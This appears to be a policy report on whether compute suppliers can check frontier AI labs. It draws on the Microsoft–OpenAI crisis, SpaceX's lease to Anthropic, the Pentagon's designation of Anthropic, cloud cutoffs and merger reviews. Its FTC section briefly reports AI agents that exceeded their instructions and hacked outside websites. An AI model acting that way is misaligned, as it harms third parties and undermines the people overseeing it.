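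After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any other employee who wanted to leave. By 18 November its lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company they could join, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to withhold compute.

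Several of the people involved testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. She said it made the employees' threats to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Sutskever said he had reversed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

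Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the offer as an attempt to keep the team together. He expected employees to leave in large numbers and did not want recruiters to hire them away one by one. Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's lab, xAI.

Microsoft's position as supplier made its offer believable. Staff who quit a lab normally leave the model weights behind and may wait months for chips. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The board could not stop the chief executive it had dismissed from continuing much the same work in Microsoft's data centres.

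Nadella also influenced the choice of new directors. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested another, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. He mostly suggested business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

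This case weakens the hope for an independent check. OpenAI's board was the only body that could overrule its chief executive, and OpenAI's supplier, Microsoft, helped undo the board's decision. In Microsoft's defence, the board had explained itself poorly, and Nadella said he could not get a straight answer about its reasons. Nobody has shown that Altman had given a dangerous order, and many employees would probably have threatened to leave anyway, because their shares depended on the company's survival. But in a real emergency, a supplier would probably also have to decide quickly, with poor information and a large investment to protect.

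The trial also suggested that close ties may not keep a supplier well informed. The 2023 agreement allowed Microsoft to place 20 of its own engineers inside OpenAI, yet Nadella told the court that the board's explanation had not convinced him and that he had suspected jealousy or miscommunication.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at an annual rate of eightyfold, while SpaceX had chips that xAI's Grok models did not need, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Elon Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, now said he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed.

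Musk wrote in a post that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Suppliers rarely claim so openly the power to refuse a frontier developer. But it is unclear whether Anthropic agreed to this condition. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that it was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, pointed out that Musk gave no threshold for harm, so he might be the only judge of it.

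SpaceX made the question harder to settle by arguing that it did not have to publish the contracts. The US securities regulator asked about this in May, because companies must file any contract on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on these agreements, since either side could end them on 90 days' notice and other customers would easily take the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

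By October the two companies had agreed to a much larger deal, which Anthropic described in its own stock market filing.

| Term | SpaceX's June prospectus | Anthropic's October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
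| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The 90-day exit requires no finding of harm, so SpaceX can eventually take the compute back for any reason. Musk's stated reason for wanting this freedom was commercial. He said SpaceX might need the chips itself if compute became "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. But the exit is far too slow to serve as a safeguard. If Musk had decided in November 2026 that Claude was harming humanity, the published terms would have kept SpaceX supplying it until at least April 2027. His claimed right to reclaim the compute would matter only if the contracts also let SpaceX suspend service immediately.

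Refusing has also become more expensive for SpaceX. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion, came from a customer that it does not name but that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest stayed at its third-quarter level. SpaceX could limit the loss from refusing by finding new tenants, but only while chips remained scarce.

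Anthropic would suffer too, because SpaceX could leave before other suppliers had built replacement capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic has $213.8 billion of compute arrangements that are conditional or can be terminated, but expects only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027.

SpaceX owns xAI, which gives it an incentive to cut Anthropic off that most suppliers do not have. It would lose rent, but some of Anthropic's customers might switch to Grok. SpaceX is therefore less likely to ignore real misconduct for the sake of an investment, but it also has a reason to find harm where there is none.

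Musk could benefit from this power without using it, because Anthropic might change how Claude answers political questions, or avoid a product that competes with Grok, for fear of losing its data centres. If he did cut Anthropic off for a good reason, many people would assume he was trying to hurt a competitor. Even his sincere judgement may be hard to predict, given how quickly he changed his mind about Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

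The lease gives mixed evidence about independent checks. SpaceX can end the supply and has claimed a right to do so because of harm, a claim Anthropic's other suppliers have not made in public. But an independent check also needs a standard for what counts as harm and a judge who does not gain from finding harm.

### The Pentagon's order to contractors

The third dispute began when Anthropic refused, in its contracts, to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross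 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. He also ordered the military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

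Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. Read literally, Hegseth's order required them to stop renting data centres to Anthropic and stop selling Claude to their customers. Anthropic would have lost most of its compute and close to half its revenue. The government was trying to use the suppliers' power of refusal to punish Anthropic for setting limits on the use of its own model.

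The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower, excluding its products from the department's national security systems. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to all customers except the department, according to KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google read it the same way. Amazon said it was helping customers move the department's workloads to alternatives, and that they could keep using Claude for other work, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*.

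These statements covered the resale of Claude and joint projects, and did not directly mention the compute Anthropic uses for training. But Amazon and Google evidently kept supplying it, since they signed larger deals with Anthropic in the following months.

Other companies were more nervous. The California court found that defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the risk of dealing with it.

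The cloud companies may have stood firm partly because they had invested so much money in Anthropic. But they made their statements after the narrower letter had arrived, when they could obey the government without giving up much. Nobody knows what they would have done if Hegseth had enforced his original order.

Even so, the dispute shows a possible benefit of the ties between suppliers and developers. A supplier with no stake in a developer's survival can easily drop it when a powerful official complains, while a large investment makes it easier to resist improper pressure to cut the developer off. But the same investment makes it harder to refuse an improper order from the developer, and dividing authority requires suppliers that will do both.

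Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She called the ban on contractors a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through its business partners. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. Her ruling blocks the ban unless a higher court reverses it.

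The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage the military's purchases of AI during an armed conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, since it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

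The September ruling may discourage suppliers from refusing the government. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, even without a hostile motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that this would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. If she is right, a cloud company that blocked a military use of AI could be designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was.

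The court records also show that a developer has little control over a model once a customer has a working copy. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. Its limits on using the model for surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Only the department, or a company running the model for it, could have stopped a prohibited use.

### Two customers that cloud companies cut off

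In January 2021, a few days after a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Amazon said that over several weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts. Amazon gave about a day's notice, and Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks, until it found another host.

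The refusal cost Amazon very little. Amazon was not an investor in Parler, and Parler's bills were tiny compared with the roughly $45 billion in revenue that Amazon's cloud business had earned the year before. Apple and Google had already removed Parler from their app stores, so Amazon did not have to act first. Still, the case shows that a cloud company can take a customer offline within days if the contract allows it, and that a court may let the decision stand.

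In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The *Guardian* and two partner publications had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft had hired outside lawyers to investigate. It disabled the services despite its long commercial relationship with the Israeli military, much of which continued.

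Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data. It relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought. These records supported parts of the newspaper report, but Microsoft had not discovered the problem from them. In May, after months of employee protests, it had published a review that found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists with sources inside the unit revealed the content and purpose of the data, which Microsoft could not see.

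Microsoft also acted late. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first story, well before the refusal, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud.

### What the cases have in common

| Dispute | Tie between supplier and customer | What the supplier did | Effect on the case for an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Large investment, exclusive supply, licence to the models | Offered jobs to the dismissed chief executive and staff | Weakens it |
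| SpaceX and Anthropic, 2026 | Large lease, and ownership of a rival lab | Claimed a right to reclaim compute | Mixed |
| Cloud companies and Anthropic, 2026 | Investments, supply contracts, resale of Claude | Continued working with Anthropic outside defence | Mixed |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Small hosting contract | Suspended the whole service | Supports it a little |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Military cloud contract | Disabled some services | Supports it a little |

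The suppliers refused service to Parler and Unit 8200, where they had little money at stake. In the disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic, where they had far more, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all acted in ways that protected their investments. The simple model of a supplier's choice predicts this pattern, but other explanations also fit. For example, Parler and Unit 8200 were the customers with the most public evidence of misuse against them.

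Publicity may influence suppliers as much as money does. Amazon acted after an attack that millions had watched on television, and Microsoft acted after a newspaper investigation. An executive planning to misuse a model would try to keep the plan secret, so a supplier would probably have to act on much weaker evidence and without public pressure.

No compute supplier is publicly known to have refused a frontier training run on safety grounds. Google has turned down its own researchers' requests for compute, but the known reasons were commercial. A supplier might have refused privately, or a developer might have changed its plans after a supplier asked awkward questions. Perhaps no developer has yet proposed a run that a reasonable supplier would have refused.

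These cases are weak evidence of how often suppliers would refuse an improper order, because the supplier did not clearly face one in any of the three disputes involving a developer. Even if the supplier had faced one in all three and consented each time, that would not prove much, since a supplier that refuses 63 percent of improper orders would still consent to three in a row about one time in 20. The sample is also skewed towards disputes that ended up in court or in the newspapers, and a developer that accepted a supplier's refusal would have little reason to tell anyone.

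## Why merger reviews left the partnerships in place

Competition authorities in the United Kingdom, Germany, the European Union and the United States have examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, but none has undone any of them. In most cases, officials concluded that they could not review the partnership as a merger, so they never decided whether it harmed competition.

### Control and competition

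Officials who review a deal ask whether it gives one company enough control over another to count as a merger and, if it does, whether it would harm competition, for example by raising prices or leaving customers with fewer products to choose from. Neither answer shows whether a compute supplier could still afford to refuse to supply a developer.

The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy without a formal right to do so, and a controlling interest is full legal control. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

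A deal must also have a sufficient link to the UK for the CMA to review it. Either the target's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, or the two companies must together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service. If the deal has already gone through, the CMA must act within four months of completion or of the date the main facts became known, whichever is later.

The European Commission can review a deal only if one company gains lasting "decisive influence" over another, meaning the power to determine or block its strategic decisions. This is a stricter test than material influence.

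American merger law sets no minimum level of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to buy any part of another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts shares bought solely as an investment. Section 8 forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing companies.

| Jurisdiction | Smallest tie the authorities can review | Test of harm |
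|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Material influence | Substantial lessening of competition |
| European Union | Decisive influence on a lasting basis | Significant impediment to effective competition |
| United States, section 7 | Any part of a company's shares or assets | Effect may be to lessen competition substantially |
| United States, section 8 | A shared director or officer | None, if the two companies compete |

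### Four British decisions

Between September 2024 and March 2025 the CMA decided four cases involving large technology companies and AI labs, each on a different ground.

| Deal | Date of decision | Counted as a merger? | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
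| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Google did not have material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |

The lab Inflection made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its founders, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treated this as a merger because a team that brings its know-how can carry on its old business inside the new employer. The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors could easily copy its features. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer quoted by Steptoe, warned that a vast number of companies might now have to check whether hiring staff counted as a merger.

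While reviewing a separate deal, the CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share of the chatbot market, reasoning that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Six months later, it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

The CMA ended its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because the deal was too small to meet its thresholds. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes convertible into non-voting shares, and it had a right to be consulted on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a contract to supply compute can give the supplier material influence over a developer that comes to depend on it. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had gained such influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold, and the CMA found no product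 or service for which the two companies' combined share of supply reached a quarter.

Anthropic's UK turnover would probably exceed the CMA's threshold today. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic had $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and if only 2 percent of that came from the UK, its UK revenue for those six months would be about $326 million. However, the CMA would also need to show that Amazon's influence had recently increased, because the four-month limit for reviewing the rights Amazon already had in 2024 has passed.

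The CMA did decide the question of influence in Google's case, and its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. It had a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic did not depend on Google, because it bought most of its compute from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The CMA also read the companies' internal documents, which showed a lot of contact between them, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

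The CMA had similarly found that none of Microsoft's agreements with the French lab Mistral was significant enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*.

### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI escaped review

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return showed a new degree of control over OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exercise material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had such influence, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

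The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition for his return. But the CMA thought that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support.

The CMA found that Microsoft could use compute to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI, even after January 2025, when Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy some capacity elsewhere. In early 2023 OpenAI had gone to Microsoft to discuss working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI had also found new investors, suppliers and commercial partners in ways that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA therefore decided that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not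 determine it.

The CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had acquired over OpenAI in 2019. Its staff had not thought the original investment worth investigating, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a note about its new agreement with OpenAI, and they again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably held the same influence since 2019. By then the time limit for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed, although hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of OpenAI until late 2022.

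The CMA's reasoning about compute also conflicts with the aims of divided authority. OpenAI's use of other suppliers helped show that Microsoft did not control the lab, but it also means that Microsoft would have less effect if it refused to supply compute. A merger authority would be more likely to object to a supplier that could halt a lab's training on its own.

### Germany and the European Union

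Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded, in November 2023, that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. German merger law covers any deal that gives one company "competitively significant influence" over another, a test about as broad as the British one, and the office thought Microsoft had probably gained such influence in 2019. But the law also requires a substantial connection to Germany, and OpenAI had no substantial operations there at the time. The office said it might review the partnership again if Microsoft's influence grew.

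The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In June Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She added that the Commission would use the separate rules on anticompetitive agreements, which do not require control, to ask further questions about the exclusive terms.

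The Commission came closer to reviewing the Inflection deal. Seven EU countries had asked it to, although the deal was too small for them to review under their own merger rules. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about two biotechnology companies that the Commission could not accept requests from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter.

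### The United States and Google's AI investments

The most direct attempt to break one of these ties came in a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. That November the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies that included requiring Google to sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, including its stake in Anthropic.

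In February 2025, Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products, which would help its much larger rivals, according to Mintz (2025). The government dropped its demand for a sale within weeks. In the Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 7 March, the plaintiffs said that evidence gathered since November showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". They still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so they asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Google could keep its existing stakes, including the one in Anthropic, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported.

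The notice would have closed a gap in American merger law. Companies normally have to tell the government before buying a large amount of voting shares (the minimum was $126.4 million in 2025), but they can usually buy billions of dollars of non-voting shares without filing anything. The proposal would have required Google to give 30 days' notice before buying "any interest", however small, in a company with a generative AI product.

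Judge Mehta rejected even a duty to report investments. He wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September that Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts and not by acquiring companies, so such a duty would not fit the offence. He also refused to order the sale of Chrome. Google may no longer make exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and it must share some search data with competitors. The judge did not decide whether Google's stake in Anthropic harms competition, because the case was not about that.

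Section 8 has had a little more effect, at least as a warning. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department told the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit that companies should not be able to avoid section 8 by sending an observer instead of a director. But the seat was a minor part of Microsoft's influence, and giving it up did not affect its investment or the supply of compute.

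The FTC's staff report on the partnerships, published the same month, led to no merger case, but a broader FTC investigation of Microsoft has continued. Fortune (2025) reported that Lina Khan signed a formal demand for information before she left as chair, and that the inquiry passed to her successor, Andrew Ferguson. Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that officials had asked rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. By February 2026 at least half a dozen competitors had received demands for information, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The FTC is investigating whether Microsoft has illegally monopolised parts of the market for business computing, so it would not have to prove that Microsoft controls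 OpenAI. But Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusive right in April, so the FTC has less to remedy.

The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia arranged a licence from Groq, a chip designer, to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia hired Groq's founder as part of the deal, much as Microsoft had hired Inflection's. The department is also reportedly looking into Nvidia's $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Tom's Hardware, *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*).

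The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed on 30 September 2026, is separate from the merger reviews and concerns dangers to consumers. The Associated Press linked it to AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites, in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded records of safety incidents from both labs in October. The investigation could lead to rules on how the labs test their models, but probably not to any change in who owns or supplies the labs.

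### How regulators stopped Nvidia from buying Arm

Merger authorities can stop a deal between companies at different stages of production. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to chip makers, from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $40 billion. The CMA and the European Commission opened in-depth investigations, and in December 2021 the FTC sued to block the purchase. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal two months later.

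Arm supplied designs to a large part of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors in data centres and cars. It made no chips itself, so it had good reason to license to all of them. The FTC argued that Nvidia's ownership would give Arm a reason to withhold or delay designs for Nvidia's rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that Arm earned $2 on each chip a rival sold and Nvidia made $50 on each of its own. Cutting off the rival would be profitable if more than 4 percent of the rival's lost sales went to Nvidia. The rivals also gave Arm confidential information about their plans, which Nvidia might have been able to use.

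Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm was easier for regulators to challenge than the AI partnerships. Nvidia would have owned all of Arm, so it would clearly have gained control, and it needed approval before it could complete the deal. Several of Arm's customers also objected. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by contrast, bought minority stakes in stages, with few or no votes, in labs that wanted their money.

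Even a full review of those stakes would probably have focused on whether a supplier would refuse too many customers. Regulators feared this with Arm, and the CMA feared that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies. But divided authority fails when a supplier refuses too seldom, and merger authorities have no established test for that. They would have little reason to worry about a supplier that never turned away a paying customer.

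### Stakes without votes and growth from within

The CMA reasonably took Google's lack of voting rights as a sign that it had little influence over Anthropic. But even a non-voting stake makes it more costly for a cloud provider to refuse to supply the lab, and a merger authority assessing the investor's power over the lab has no reason to calculate that cost.

American law might apply to such a stake, because section 7 covers any part of a company's shares. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and supplied it with paint and fabric for decades. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the holding broke section 7, because it had helped du Pont win orders not earned on merit alone. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares but not their voting rights. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and required du Pont to sell the shares.

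The du Pont case suggests that the US government could challenge a stake even if it is old or carries no votes. The government would still need to show harm to competition. It could argue that Amazon's shares in Anthropic help Amazon win compute orders that would otherwise go to other suppliers. That would be hard to prove while Anthropic also spends heavily with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

Merger authorities have even less power over integration within a single company. Merger law applies only when a company acquires something from somebody else, and Google developed most of its AI business itself. Google bought DeepMind when the lab was small and had almost nothing to sell, and DeepMind's later merger with Google Brain was an internal reorganisation. SpaceX's purchase of xAI would probably not have counted as a merger in the UK either, because UK merger law already treats two companies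 under common control as one.

Strict enforcement against investments alone could leave authority over AI even less divided. A cloud company that could not buy part of an independent lab might spend the money on a lab of its own, which would have no outside board and no right to switch to another cloud provider.

### The case for caution and the replies to it

Regulators had reasonable grounds not to block the partnerships. A new lab needs billions of dollars and a great deal of compute before it has much to sell, and cloud companies can provide both. The CMA acknowledged that partnerships can help labs bring models to market faster. Without money and compute from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might have become a much weaker competitor to OpenAI, or might have sold itself outright to one of the two cloud companies.

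Predictions are also difficult in a market that changes this fast. Judge Mehta wrote that his task required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte". Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms while the CMA was still investigating the partnership, and twice more in the following 14 months. Each change gave OpenAI more freedom. A regulator that had forced the companies apart in 2023 might have broken up an arrangement that was already loosening.

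Critics of the CMA said government pressure to put economic growth first may have influenced its decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Ministers had replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 with a former head of Amazon's British business. The timing looks bad, but the European Commission had reached much the same conclusion about Microsoft's control eight months earlier, and the CMA's published reasons are detailed and plausible. The CMA also stressed that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless, as National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* also reports.

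A better criticism is that officials waited for evidence until it was too late to use it. They could have required early notice of investments in AI labs, including purchases of non-voting shares, without restricting the investments. This would have meant some paperwork for the companies. Judge Mehta may well have been right that a case about search contracts was the wrong place to impose such a requirement, but a legislature could apply it to every large compute supplier.

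Anthropic's argument against a forced sale is also weaker than it was in February 2025, when the company was private and Google's shares in it had few possible buyers. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so Google could sell its stake gradually, although selling so large a stake without pushing the price down would still take a long time. Their supply contract would still tie the two companies together after a sale, and no merger authority has suggested ending it.

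## Whether competition would keep suppliers independent

A supplier that earns most of its revenue from one developer can hardly afford to refuse it. Competition might change that if many companies rented data centres to many developers. A supplier with twenty equal customers would lose only 5 percent of its revenue by refusing one, and could probably find a replacement. Shorter contracts with more customers would also give a supplier and a developer fewer chances to trade favours.

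The difficulty is that a developer refused by one supplier can go to another.

### One willing seller is enough

Suppose that three suppliers could each handle a whole job, and that each independently refuses 80 percent of improper orders. The chance that all three refuse is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51 percent. The developer gets its compute the other 49 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if there were only one supplier. With ten suppliers, all of them refuse only 11 percent of the time. Each extra supplier makes an improper order more likely to succeed, the reverse of the earlier two-consent calculation, in which both parties had to agree.

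Competition could still help if it made each supplier much more willing to refuse. Because the developer needs only one supplier to comply, three suppliers would each have to refuse 93 percent of improper orders, and ten would each have to refuse 98 percent, to block as many as a single supplier that refuses 80 percent. But a single supplier that depended heavily on the developer might refuse only 30 percent, while three independent suppliers that each refused 80 percent would together block about 51 percent. Nobody has measured how much dependence affects a supplier's willingness to refuse, so it is hard to say which case is more realistic.

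The calculation probably overstates how well the market would restrain developers, because developers choose which suppliers to ask. A developer with something to hide would start with the supplier that asks the fewest questions, and if one supplier never refuses, refusals by the others make no difference. A supplier that expects a competitor to take the job also has less reason to turn it down, since refusing would lose the profit without preventing the harm.

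Competition protects developers from unfair refusals. If each supplier wrongly refuses 5 percent of proper orders, a developer with only one supplier has one proper order in 20 blocked. If it can turn to three suppliers whose errors are independent, all three will refuse only one proper order in 8,000. This protection is valuable to a lab like Anthropic, which rents data centres from companies that own rival labs.

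### Who owns the compute

A large job may be too big for any one supplier to take over. If the developer needs two of the three suppliers, or all three, the market starts to work like a check:

| Suppliers the job needs | Chance that an improper order gets its compute |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 49% |
| Any two of the three | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% |

The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how much compute the developer needs and who else has it. Of the five companies that own most AI compute, Google has the largest share, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

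Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in multiples of the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
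| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta's lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceX's lab (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

To replace all of Anthropic's suppliers at once, a company would have needed about twice the compute that SpaceX's lab was using. Very few companies could have provided that much, and most of them were already supplying Anthropic.

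The smaller clouds are the obvious source of new competition, but they depend on a few customers far more than Amazon or Google does. CoreWeave earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. By the autumn of 2025 it had more customers, but contracts with OpenAI (up to $22.4 billion) and Meta (up to $14.2 billion) made up more than half of its $55.6 billion backlog of orders. Even Oracle, which is much larger and has an old and profitable software business, relied on OpenAI for roughly $300 billion of the $523 billion in future revenue it had under contract in December 2025.

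The AI Now Institute points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages in data, staff and routes to customers that CoreWeave and Oracle lack. These advantages would help them survive the loss of a developer, so they are best placed to refuse one. But they also have the most complicated motives, because they have their own models and investments in labs. CoreWeave has no lab of its own, but Nvidia owns part of it.

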